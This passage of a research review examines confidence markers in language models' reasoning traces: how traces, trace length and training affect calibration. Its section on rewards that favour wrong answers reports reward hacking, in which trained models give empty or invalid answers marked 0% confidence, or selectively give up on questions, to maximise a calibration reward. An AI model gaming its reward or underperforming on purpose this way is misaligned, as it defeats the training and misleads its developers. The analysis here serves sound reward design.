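GPT-4.1 may also encode facts that R1-Distill-Qwen-32B does not. If it used firmer wording when an answer matched those facts, its edits would have added information about correctness to the trace and raised AUROC. The stable accuracy suggests that GPT-4.1 did not correct many answers, but it could still have worded right and wrong answers differently. Yoon and colleagues inspected 100 traces for each kind of edit and found that 91 of the hedge edits and all of the deletions met their criteria. Those criteria covered whether GPT-4.1 had removed the right material and kept the rest faithful, but not whether it had treated right and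 wrong answers alike. A fixed list of word substitutions would avoid this problem because it contains no information about which answers are right.

Another approach is to tell the model to write differently. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, identified phrases that went with higher confidence on multiple-choice questions, surprisingly including "maybe" and "perhaps". They measured confidence mainly as the probability of the chosen option, so their results are only indirect evidence about confidence stated in words. When they told seven models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to confidence, ECE fell in six and stayed the same in the other. But telling the models to use those phrases also lowered ECE in five of the seven, so the added instruction may have mattered more than the phrases. It also changed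 accuracy substantially in some models.

### Adding slow thinking to instruct models

Yoon and colleagues use the term "slow thinking" for considering alternatives, checking answers and backtracking. If slow thinking makes stated confidence track correctness better, it should also help models that weren't specially trained to do it. To test this, they prompted three instruct models with three example traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on other trivia questions.

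All three models improved on ECE, the Brier score and AUROC on both recall sets. On NonambigQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.338 to 0.126 and its AUROC rose from 0.573 to 0.715. These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of the examples, because the baseline was a two-turn prompt that scored worse than the study's ordinary prompt on most measures. Compared with the ordinary prompt, GLM-4 still improved greatly, with ECE falling from 0.246 to 0.126 and AUROC rising from 0.643 to 0.715. On the same comparison, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's ECE fell only from 0.297 to 0.269, and its AUROC dropped from 0.720 to 0.696.

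A model can get some of the calibration benefit by imitating a few traces in its prompt. The researchers did not test three short, direct examples for comparison, so the models may have learned from the traces to sound less certain, without using the added reasoning to judge their answers.

### Reasoning for longer

To test whether a longer trace would improve the marker further, Yoon and colleagues added "Wait," to the end of finished traces so that the model would continue reasoning. The Brier score on NonambigQA did not reliably improve.

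Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, found a large benefit from added reasoning when they started from none. They gave DeepSeek R1-32B (R1-Distill-Qwen-32B) a growing reasoning budget on 270 questions, including 66 from TriviaQA, 40 from SimpleQA, and others on general knowledge and mathematics. When the budget ran out, they cut off the trace. If the model finished early, they added "Wait," to make it continue.

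They compared the markers with semantic entropy, a measure of output consistency. To calculate it, they sampled ten answers to each question without reasoning, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how widely the answers were spread across groups. On the fact-retrieval questions, the results were:

| Source of confidence | Average tokens | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker without reasoning | 16 | 51% | 0.66 |
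| Marker after forced reasoning | 223 | 53% | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 177 | 47% | 0.89 |

A few hundred tokens of reasoning made the marker almost as informative as ten separate answers and hardly changed accuracy. Across all 270 questions, mean confidence in right answers stayed near 95%, while confidence in wrong ones fell to about 80%. The model remained overconfident, but a reader could more easily tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

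The mix of questions probably exaggerates this ability, because the model answers about 72% of TriviaQA correctly but only about 7% of SimpleQA. The mix was the same with and without reasoning, so it doesn't account for the whole improvement, but reasoning may have helped the model notice which questions were obscure. The study used only 40 SimpleQA questions, and the model answered too few of them correctly to show how well the markers work on SimpleQA alone.

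Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, addressed that question more directly and got a less favorable result. They ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort on five benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% from low to high effort and ECE fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose much more. Extra reasoning therefore raised the models' confidence on recall questions more than their accuracy.

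Mei and colleagues then looked at questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. ECE on these questions equals the average stated confidence, because every answer is wrong. Between low and high effort, it rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and by 2 for Claude. Because the model repeats these errors even when it has more time, they may be especially likely to come from a firm false belief. Mei and colleagues did not report AUROC, so confidence in right answers could have risen by the same amount, leaving discrimination unchanged.

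They suggest that longer reasoning reinforces a mistaken line of thought. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) offers a similar hypothesis, that more reasoning makes a model's account more self-consistent and so raises its stated confidence. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) provides some related evidence from a multimodal model working on visual mathematics problems. The probability the model assigned to its eventual answer grew at about the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. However, this was answer-token probability, which stated confidence does not necessarily follow.

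The studies conflict less than they appear to. Podolak and Verma found the clearest benefit in going from no trace to a short one, whereas Mei and colleagues' models already reasoned at the lowest effort setting. Podolak and Verma also told their model to keep reassessing its confidence and to avoid overestimating it. For recall, a few hundred tokens may be enough to bring up the main candidate answers, after which the model mostly repeats itself.

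Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, asked models to judge how confident experts were in statements about climate and health. Recent reasoning models were right 48.7% of the time, and larger reasoning budgets made them more overconfident. A system with search reached 89.3%. The task depended on information that search can add but reasoning alone may not supply, and the models were estimating the experts' confidence rather than their own.

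### Having a model review the trace

Researchers can also ask a model to look for faults in a trace. Mei and colleagues gave a finished trace and answer to the same model in a new session and asked how likely the answer was to be right, without letting the model change it. They tried a neutral prompt, one that asked the model to identify flaws, and one that asked for flaws but hid the original confidence.

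On SimpleQA, the neutral prompt raised average ECE, and both fault-finding prompts lowered it. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini improved, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident, and the share of its markers between 90 and 95% nearly doubled. A fault-finding prompt may help on a hard set mainly by lowering confidence in all answers. On StrategyQA, an easier set, the prompt that hid the original confidence slightly increased ECE.

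One SimpleQA question asks when the Pakistani minister Khusro Bakhtiar announced that the government was considering a business council with China. The correct answer is June 2019, and all three models got it wrong:

| Model | Answer | Original confidence | Neutral review | Fault-finding review | Fault-finding, confidence hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2019 | 40% | 30% | 25% | 10% |
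| DeepSeek R1 | December 2018 | 95% | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| o3-mini | June 2016 | 70% | 30% | 20% | 40% |

o3-mini's trace contained little beyond a vague memory of news reports, and its confidence fell sharply when it reviewed the trace. DeepSeek R1's trace contained an exact meeting date, references to official sources, and a term of office that ended in April 2019, which ruled out the correct answer. In its last review, DeepSeek R1 found no substantive flaws and claimed that the trace matched verified historical records, though it had no records to check. A reviewer without outside information can easily notice missing detail, but it may accept false detail that fits together well.

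The Claude result also shows how a review can lower confidence for an irrelevant reason. When the original confidence was hidden, Claude's review listed the lack of a specific month and year as a flaw in the answer. The researchers had apparently removed the answer line along with the confidence, and the 10% score partly reflects that omission.

### Trace length as a rival signal

A program can also estimate confidence without asking the model for it, by counting how much the model wrote. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, ranked answers by the length of their traces, treating shorter traces as more confident. They also added trace length to stated confidence after putting the two on a common scale. When models stated their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, the AUROCs were:

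| Model | NonambigQA, marker | NonambigQA, length | NonambigQA, both | TriviaQA, marker | TriviaQA, length | TriviaQA, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.667 | 0.531 | 0.619 | 0.728 | 0.608 | 0.735 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 0.757 | 0.668 | 0.754 | 0.793 | 0.726 | 0.807 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 0.800 | 0.729 | 0.797 | 0.841 | 0.791 | 0.843 |
| OpenThinker2-32B | 0.779 | 0.732 | 0.786 | 0.862 | 0.841 | 0.882 |
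| iw-SFT-32B | 0.790 | 0.737 | 0.788 | 0.814 | 0.813 | 0.839 |

Length was close to useless for the instruct model on NonambigQA but quite informative for the four reasoning models. It was also informative when the prompt did not mention confidence, so the signal can't simply be a by-product of the model reasoning about its confidence.

Across ten datasets and three prompts, the combined score was the best of the three scores for the reasoning models in about 110 of 120 comparisons. Adding length made almost no difference on NonambigQA with numerical confidence, which was an exception. It helped more when the models chose from ten phrases, raising Skywork-OR1-32B's AUROC from 0.726 to 0.769. Many answers share the same phrase, and length can rank those answers.

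Much of the information in trace length seems to come from hesitation. Devic and colleagues examined words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps", which tend to appear where the model could easily have continued differently. For OpenThinker2-32B, just counting "maybe" gave an AUROC of 0.763 on NonambigQA and 0.814 on TriviaQA, slightly better than length. The researchers chose the best word for each dataset using the same answers they tested it on, so these figures are a little optimistic.

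That result fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that deleting hedges improved discrimination. Hedges can be more common in traces that end in wrong answers, and so help an outside program detect errors, even if the model doesn't need them to judge its own answer. Similarly, a link between length and error doesn't mean that shortening a trace would make its answer more likely to be right. Models write more on questions that are hard for them, and forcing every trace to the same length would probably remove the link.

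Trace length has not solved the problem of very hard recall. Devic and colleagues found that both length and stated confidence tended to become less informative on difficult subsets where accuracy was poor. Accuracy in these experiments ranged from 37 to 90%, and models of this size score far below that on SimpleQA. Trace length would still be a useful baseline there, because a marker that ranks answers no better than length adds little for someone who can already see the trace.

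### Visible alternatives or hidden knowledge

Podolak and Verma consider two explanations for the marker. The model might have an internal estimate of its uncertainty and report it, or it might have no usable estimate until it has written out possible answers, in which case the marker summarizes the alternatives in the trace. They favor the second explanation and tested it by having a different model, GPT-4o-mini, read the traces.

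GPT-4o-mini listed the candidate answers in a trace, then predicted which one DeepSeek R1-32B would choose. The researchers measured how widely GPT-4o-mini's probabilities were spread over the list. A wide spread meant the trace left the outcome uncertain. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, this measure separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, close to the 0.851 of DeepSeek's own markers.

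The test had a flaw that favors the summary explanation. The prompt required GPT-4o-mini to add the correct answer to the list of candidates, even if the trace never mentioned it. The list therefore always contained at least two named answers when DeepSeek was wrong, but might contain only one when DeepSeek was right and had considered nothing else. Longer lists can produce a wider spread, so the measure may have tracked correctness because of how the list was built. GPT-4o-mini could also have recognized some of the correct answers.

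Even without this flaw, the two measures could have similar AUROCs and still disagree about individual answers. The correlation between their rankings was 0.57 in absolute value, so much of the variation in each is unexplained by the other. Podolak and Verma's claim that almost the entire confidence signal is accessible in the trace goes further than this evidence supports.

Their own results also suggest that the model has information about its uncertainty before it writes a trace. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.89 on fact retrieval using answers produced without reasoning, so the probabilities behind those answers must have contained the information. Without a trace, the model was just bad at turning it into a stated number.

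Other evidence also suggests that visible alternatives affect stated confidence. When Mei and colleagues asked models for five guesses before a final answer, calibration improved for every model except Claude, while accuracy stayed roughly constant. When Yoon and colleagues deleted alternatives from the trace, stated confidence rose sharply. But the model still had an AUROC of 0.728 on NonambigQA after those deletions, compared with 0.618 without a trace, so it was using something other than the number of visible candidates. It may have relied on how specific the remaining supporting facts were, or on its own knowledge of whether they were true.

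Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found a weaker connection between the reasoning trace and stated confidence in models that handle images and text. Using visual mathematics problems, they replaced the image description, the reasoning or the answer with an alternative and measured how much the confidence distribution changed. In Qwen3-VL-4B, replacing the reasoning made little difference in 18 to 23% of cases, and replacing the answer made little difference in 58 to 72%. In a version trained for better calibration, the figures were higher, at 34 to 48% for reasoning and 78 to 89% for answers.

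When they hid growing portions of the trace from the model, its confidence fell modestly, then rose once the whole trace was hidden. They take this as evidence that the model barely uses the trace. It could also mean that the model has a high default confidence, which a full trace can lower. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B behaved similarly on NonambigQA, where its mean confidence was roughly 82% without a trace and 69% with one.

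Yang and colleagues also measured confidence just before expressions of doubt such as "wait" and again at the end of the sentence that followed. Confidence changed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for Qwen3-VL-4B and 49.0% for the calibrated version, and it didn't consistently fall in either. A single "wait" may be a stylistic habit, so this doesn't show that confidence would also be unaffected by a competing answer to a factual question.

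For factual recall, the results best fit a mixed explanation in which the text of the trace strongly affects how high the stated confidence is, while the ranking of answers depends partly on information that remains after the hedges and alternatives are removed. To separate the two more cleanly, researchers could replace the names and dates in each trace with neutral labels and give it to a reader that never sees the original question. The reader could then use the alternatives and the hesitation but could not check the facts against its own memory. If its ratings predicted correctness as well as the original model's confidence markers did, and agreed with them answer by answer, the case that stated confidence summarizes the trace would be much stronger. If its ratings did worse, that would suggest the original model also uses knowledge outside the visible trace, which researchers can also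 look for in the model's internal activations.

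## How markers arise when training does not reward calibration

Outcome-based reinforcement learning gives a right answer 1 point and anything else 0, whatever confidence the model states. If a model has a 30% chance of being right on a factual question, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns nothing, so the model should always guess. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025), which introduced RLCR, argues that this reward encourages overconfident guessing. The scoring explains the guessing but not the overconfidence, since an answer scores the same with low stated confidence as with high.

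### Why the reward misses the marker

Rewarding right answers reinforces whatever marker they carry, high or low. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, the model writes several responses to the same question. Training then makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely, word by word, including the marker. A right answer marked 99% makes "99%" more likely in that position, and a right answer marked 20% does the same for "20%". On average the two effects cancel, so right answers don't favor high markers.

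For example, suppose that after a certain right answer the model writes 99% nine times in ten and 20% the rest of the time. Rewarding a response marked 99% raises the internal score behind that marker in proportion to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Rewarding one marked 20% lowers the same score in proportion to 0.9. The average change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Wang and colleagues derive the general formula. If the model writes marker i with probability πᵢ, the expected push on its score is

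πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where uᵢ is the expected reward after writing that marker and J is the average reward over all markers. When the reward depends only on the answer, every uᵢ equals J and the push is zero.

This result covers only the average direct effect on a marker that follows the answer. Chance can still favor one marker in a particular batch, and the reward does not correct the resulting shift. Training also changes weights that the marker shares with the reasoning, so a model that learns to answer more decisively may state higher confidence as a side effect. A statement of confidence that comes before the answer can also affect the answer itself. If "I'm only half sure" leads the model to recheck a calculation and fix it, the reward reinforces that sentence. This habit is more likely to develop on mathematics than on recall, where rechecking seldom helps.

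### Where a marker could come from

The simplest source of confidence markers is imitation of example traces that end with them. Developers often keep only the examples with correct answers, which can distort what the model learns. For example, a perfectly calibrated teacher model might state 90% confidence in 100 answers and 50% confidence in another 100. Filtering leaves 90 answers from the first group and 50 from the second, all correct, with an average stated confidence of about 76%. A student model that copies this mix of markers but answers only 30% of questions correctly will be badly overconfident.

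Format instructions are another possible source of confidence markers. A developer may require a confidence field and reward responses that include it. This makes the field appear reliably, but any number satisfies the check. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that models trained with GRPO still give right and wrong answers the same few confidence values.

A marker might also survive simply because training does not penalize it. Some researchers use the term "vestigial reasoning" for text that reinforcement learning leaves in a trace although the model no longer needs it. On this account, training rewards everything in a successful response, so a phrase that happened to accompany early successes can spread and then stay. The cancellation described above weakens the explanation for why a closing marker would spread, because accompanying success is not enough to make it more common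 on average. The explanation for why it would stay still holds, since nothing discourages a model that already writes "I'm fairly confident" after its answers from continuing to do so unless training also penalizes length.

By the same reasoning, a model without the habit should not acquire it, and there is a little evidence for this. Yoon and colleagues had to force both R1-Distill and OR1-Preview to assess their confidence. OR1-Preview is R1-Distill with further reinforcement learning for right answers, which apparently did not teach it to assess its confidence unprompted.

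### More doubt, but little information

Hedges inside the trace have become far more common with reasoning training. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, had GPT-4o label nine habits in 15,282 traces from 15 open-weight models. The questions covered mathematics, logic, images and multiple-choice knowledge, with no short-answer recall. For each habit, the researchers calculated its "lift":

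Lift = P(right | habit present) − P(right | habit absent)

Reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty in 25 to 85% of their traces, depending on the benchmark, compared with 4 to 28% for the other models. Yet in text-only models, traces that acknowledged uncertainty were correct 13.9 percentage points less often than traces that did not. Nyandwi and colleagues call this mismatch the amplification-lift gap, in which training makes behaviors more common even though they have little or no positive association with correct answers.

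Honest doubt should accompany errors, so a negative lift is not a bad sign for someone deciding which answers to trust. The more serious problem appears when comparing attempts at the same question. The researchers sampled eight traces for each of 250 mathematics problems and compared traces with and without doubt within each problem. For the reasoning model, accuracy differed by only 0.6 points. Its doubt therefore seems to reflect which problems are hard, and is almost no help in identifying which attempt at a given problem went wrong.

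Nyandwi and colleagues also report that a habit they call confidence calibration is strongly associated with correct answers. GPT-4o applied this label when a trace's certainty matched the strength of its reasoning. Text-only models were right in 99.6% of traces with the label and 20.0% of those without it, but reasoning models received it no more often than instruct models. This gap is hard to take at face value because GPT-4o could see the correct answer while labelling. A trace that expresses proper doubt about a wrong answer ought to count as calibrated, yet in a test with the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B, only 1.7% of wrong traces received the label. The researchers point out that GPT-4o also rarely applied it to lucky guesses, but GPT-4o itself decided which answers were lucky guesses. The labels for doubt are more trustworthy, since they only require spotting explicit statements.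 Three other models agreed with them well, with kappa values of 0.71 to 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A model can learn to express doubt just by imitating reasoning traces. Nyandwi and colleagues compared two versions of OLMo-3-7B that share a base model, one trained on reasoning traces and the other on ordinary replies. Before either had any reinforcement learning, the version trained on reasoning traces expressed doubt in 33.1% of its traces, compared with 1.0% for the other.

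When they told Qwen3-4B to express doubt at every step, the share of traces containing doubt rose from 55.0% to 97.6% on one set of mathematics problems, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 80.2%. On a second set, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 46.3%. The instruction also changed other things about the traces, but the results suggest that constant hedging lowers accuracy, so reinforcement learning would exert some pressure against it. The persistence argument therefore fits a marker after the answer better than it fits hedges during the reasoning. The habits in this study were mostly hedges during the reasoning. In a sample of traces, they first appeared about a third of the way through on average, long before the model committed to an answer.

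### Does ordinary reinforcement learning help or harm?

Researchers also disagree about how reinforcement learning for right answers affects markers that a prompt requests. Zeng and colleagues found that it lowered overconfidence in most of their comparisons, while Damani and colleagues conclude that it hurts calibration. However, Damani and colleagues' own results are mixed, as are those of Wang and colleagues. Each cell in the table below gives the score before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. Mean confidence is again estimated as accuracy plus ECE, capped at 100%. The last two rows come from Wang and colleagues and the others from Damani and colleagues.

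| Model and training task | Test questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 40%, 63% | 93%, 100% | 0.53, 0.37 | 0.54, 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53%, 54% | 93%, 100% | 0.40, 0.46 | 0.54, 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Mathematics | 56%, 73% | 95%, 99% | 0.39, 0.26 | 0.56, 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Five other sets | 48%, 53% | 93%, 100% | 0.45, 0.49 | 0.53, 0.52 |
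| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 16%, 62% | 95%, 100% | 0.79, 0.38 | 0.55, 0.51 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | Other sets | 48%, 51% | 96%, 99% | 0.48, 0.48 | 0.56, 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 61%, 63% | 95%, 99% | 0.34, 0.36 | 0.53, 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Other sets | 63%, 66% | 91%, 95% | 0.28, 0.29 | 0.59, 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Mathematics | 59%, 64% | 94%, 96% | 0.34, 0.32 | 0.72, 0.73 |
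| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Eight other sets | 45%, 44% | 92%, 95% | 0.47, 0.52 | 0.66, 0.64 |

Mean confidence rose in every row. ECE fell only where accuracy rose by more than confidence did, and in all four of those cases the test matched the training task. On other questions, accuracy barely changed, so most of the increase in confidence added to ECE. Whether reinforcement learning appears to help or harm calibration therefore depends largely on whether the test matches the training task.

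These other questions matter most for recall. Damani and colleagues' sets include SimpleQA and TriviaQA, but they average the results with those from science, mathematics and commonsense questions. Most of Wang and colleagues' eight sets are factual. HotpotQA does not test recall in this study, because the prompt supplies paragraphs that may or may not contain the answer.

After training on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B had an accuracy of 63%, a Brier score and ECE of 0.37, and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that marked every answer 100% would get the same scores. Qwen's calibration scores had improved with training, but its markers no longer helped identify errors.

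The zero-push argument can't explain this rise, but it is consistent with it. Damani and colleagues asked only for reasoning and an answer during training, and requested a confidence only in testing. No reward, intended or accidental, could have applied to the marker, so the change must have come through the weights it shares with the rest of the model's output. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a similar shift for Qwen3-8B with thinking turned off. During GRPO training, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

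Results from models that already wrote long traces look different. In Zeng and colleagues' 32B comparison, reinforcement learning lowered stated confidence on SimpleQA by about nine points. In a similar comparison from Yoon and colleagues' tables, ECE rose slightly from R1-Distill to OR1-Preview on both recall sets (from 0.042 to 0.052 on TriviaQA and from 0.195 to 0.219 on NonambigQA), while AUROC rose by about 0.01 on each. With 1,000 questions per set, all of these differences could be due to chance.

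Trace length may be part of the reason. The Qwen2.5-7B model that Damani and colleagues trained wrote only 92 tokens per response on HotpotQA and 142 on the other datasets, which leaves little room to consider alternatives. When they told it to analyze its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its responses on the other datasets grew to 221 tokens and its ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.39, with slightly lower accuracy. Reinforcement learning that produces short, decisive answers may push stated confidence towards 100%, while a model that keeps writing out competing answers may avoid this. Testing this would require training the same model to respond in each of these ways, since the existing studies also differ in starting model, training data and prompt.

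### Token probabilities after different kinds of training

Some of the strongest claims about training and calibration are about probabilities inside the model, not written markers. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) measures confidence by asking a model whether its own answer is correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". For classification tasks, it uses the probability of the chosen label. Across seven tasks including TriviaQA, supervised fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B cut average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879. GRPO made these confidence estimates less reliable.

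Xie and colleagues attribute the contrast to what each method optimizes. Fine-tuning matches the frequencies in its examples, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates probability on the output with the highest expected reward. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the model gets a point for judging it correctly. Always saying "Yes" earns 0.7 points on average, while saying it 70% of the time, as calibration requires, earns 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The reward therefore drives the probability of "Yes" towards 1. It doesn't push a written "70%" in the same way if the reward ignores that number. The good result for fine-tuning doesn't carry over to ordinary imitation of traces, because the training data in this study included yes/no self-checks, which gave the model direct practice in judging answers.

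In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (July 2026) compared three ways of training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same pool of problems, all in mathematics. The first trained the model to imitate a stronger model's correct traces. The second used reinforcement learning to reward right answers. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own traces and learns from the probabilities that a stronger model assigns to each word. Li and colleagues measured confidence by how sharply the model's next-word probabilities concentrated on a few words.

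Before any reasoning, they tested whether this confidence predicted which problems the model would solve. After reasoning, they sampled many traces per problem and compared a vote among all of them with a vote among the most confident tenth:

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all traces vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
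| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Reinforcement learning produced the worst confidence signal before reasoning and the most useful one afterwards. The gain was 11.4 points on one small competition set and zero on another. A study that measured confidence only before reasoning would have reached the opposite conclusion from one that measured it only afterwards.

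The result after reasoning may offer only limited support for end markers because it concerns a different task. Li and colleagues used confidence to choose among attempts at one problem, while a reader of factual answers usually has one answer to each of many questions. Concentrated probabilities across a calculation may also indicate that its steps went smoothly, but recalling a date involves few steps. In the recall results described here, reinforcement learning for right answers never raised the AUROC of stated confidence by more than about 0.03.

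### How to study unprompted markers

No published study appears to have measured how often models add confidence markers to factual answers without being asked, or how accurate those markers are. The following design would measure both.

1. Use open-weight models with visible traces, including versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Give each model 1,000 recall questions with no mention of confidence in any prompt, and sample eight traces per question. If only 2% of traces contain a marker, this still yields about 160 per model.

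2. Count a statement as an end marker only if it says how likely the final answer is to be right and appears after the model has settled on that answer. Leave out hedges about single steps and rejected candidates. Record separately whether the marker is in the trace or in the reply, since many users see only the reply.

3. Have two people label several hundred traces, and use their labels to check an automatic detector. Neither the people nor the detector should see the correct answer, because that knowledge could color their judgment, as it may have done in Nyandwi and colleagues' study. Markers may be rare, so the sample should include extra traces with words such as "sure" and "confident", plus some that the detector rejected, to estimate how many it misses.

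4. Sort phrases into a few levels before grading any answers. Do not convert "fairly sure" into a percentage, since the model never received a scale. Accuracy at each level and AUROC are enough for phrases, and ECE makes sense only for numbers.

5. Report how often markers occur for each model and training stage, and treat "no marker" as a level of its own. The invented results below show why:

| Marker | Traces | Right | Accuracy |
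|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm confident" | 60 | 36 | 60% |
| None | 900 | 270 | 30% |
| "I'm not sure" | 40 | 4 | 10% |

Among the 100 marked traces, AUROC is 0.75, so the markers are informative where they appear. Over all 1,000 traces, with the unmarked ones ranked in the middle, AUROC is only 0.56, because 900 traces have no marker to help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

6. After each finished response, ask for a confidence score as a follow-up. The prompt in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* would suit this, because it leaves the original reasoning unchanged. The scores would show whether models volunteer markers mainly when they are unusually sure or unusually doubtful.

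7. Compare marked and unmarked attempts at the same question as well as across questions. If the markers predict correctness only across questions, they may reflect difficulty, like the doubt in Nyandwi and colleagues' mathematics traces.

8. To find out where markers come from, train two copies of a model on the same traces, with closing markers left in for one copy and deleted for the other. Then give both copies reinforcement learning for right answers, with and without a penalty for length. If markers come from imitation and persist because they are free, the second copy should rarely develop them. The first should keep them until the penalty makes them costly.

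## Training a model to state calibrated confidence

If the training reward ignores the model's stated confidence, training does nothing to make that confidence accurate. Several teams have therefore made the reward depend on both the answer and the stated confidence. This has improved calibration and discrimination on factual questions of medium difficulty, but on questions as hard as SimpleQA's it has mostly lowered the stated confidence.

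### The quadratic reward

Let p be the confidence the model states, from 0 to 1, and let q be the true chance that its answer is right. Guo and colleagues reward a right answer with 2p − p² and a wrong one with −p². The average reward is then

q(2p − p²) + (1 − q)(−p²) = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

The penalty (p − q)² is zero only when the model states its true chance of being right, so doing that gives the highest average reward. That reward is then q², which rises with q, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the model has a 30% chance of correctly naming the botanist's year of death, its average reward is 0.09 if it states 30% and −0.33 if it states 95%.

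RLCR, the method from Damani and colleagues, uses the same reward in a different form. It gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence p and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The reward is 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one.

The incentive to find a better answer is weak on hard questions. Raising the chance of being right from 75% to 85% adds 0.16 to an honest model's average reward, but raising it from 5% to 15% adds only 0.02. A plain reward for right answers would add 0.10 in both cases. The penalty for overconfidence is largest on hard questions. A model that states 95% when its true chance is 5% gets an average reward of −0.81. On very hard recall questions, almost all the reward a model can gain comes from lowering its stated confidence.

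### Rewards that favor wrong answers

The logarithmic score is also a proper scoring rule, but adding it to a reward for correctness can make failure profitable. A right answer would earn 1 + ln p and a wrong one ln(1 − p). At q = 0.2, an honest guess earns

0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8 ≈ −0.30

Under this reward, a deliberately wrong answer marked 0% scores ln 1 = 0. That is higher than the expected score for an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%, as it is for most questions on a hard factual benchmark.

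Damani and colleagues prove a general condition that rules this out. At a given stated confidence p, a scoring rule may penalize a right answer more than a wrong one, and the bonus for being right must be at least as large as that difference. For the squared error, the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of one point is enough. For the logarithmic score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. Limiting confidence to between 1% and 99% would cap the difference, but the bonus would still have to be about 4.6 points.

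The problem also appeared on an artificial task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. With the logarithmic reward, it learned to give the invalid answer almost every time, so its accuracy was 0% and its expected calibration error (ECE) was a perfect 0. With the quadratic reward, it was right 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02.

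The collapse did not happen when the researchers trained on real questions from HotpotQA. Accuracy was 59.5% with the logarithmic reward and 62.1% with the quadratic reward, and AUROC was almost the same (0.68 and 0.69). Training apparently never led the model to the higher reward it could get by failing. But Tan and colleagues report that on practical datasets a model can game the reward selectively, giving up on some questions and attempting others. This might barely change average accuracy, so a study should also check accuracy on its hardest questions.

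The quadratic reward can favor deliberately wrong answers if the calibration term has too much weight. If the squared error has weight k, an honest answer with probability q of being correct earns q − kq(1 − q) on average. At q = 0.2 and k = 2, that is −0.12, less than the 0 earned by a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues show that k must not exceed 1. With no bonus for correctness, an honest model earns −q(1 − q) on average, which is highest, at 0, when the model is certain to fail or certain to succeed. When Damani and colleagues trained with such a reward, a model that had already learned to answer HotpotQA questions began writing empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

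Tan and colleagues also looked for rewards that encourage caution without giving a model an incentive to answer wrongly. One gives p, the stated confidence, for a right answer and p + ln(1 − p) for a wrong one. A model still maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, and that maximum rises with the chance of being right. But the reward penalizes overstating confidence more than understating it by the same amount. For an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stating 70% lowers the expected reward by 0.055 and stating 30% lowers it by 0.032, while under the quadratic reward both lower it by 0.04. In their experiments, models tended to be more or less confident as the shape of the reward predicted. This kind of reward might suit hard recall, where the usual error is overconfidence, but their experiments used mathematics and HotpotQA, which supplies source texts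 with the questions.

### RLCR on recall questions

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, which had no earlier instruction training, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two-thirds of them the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence between 0 and 1.

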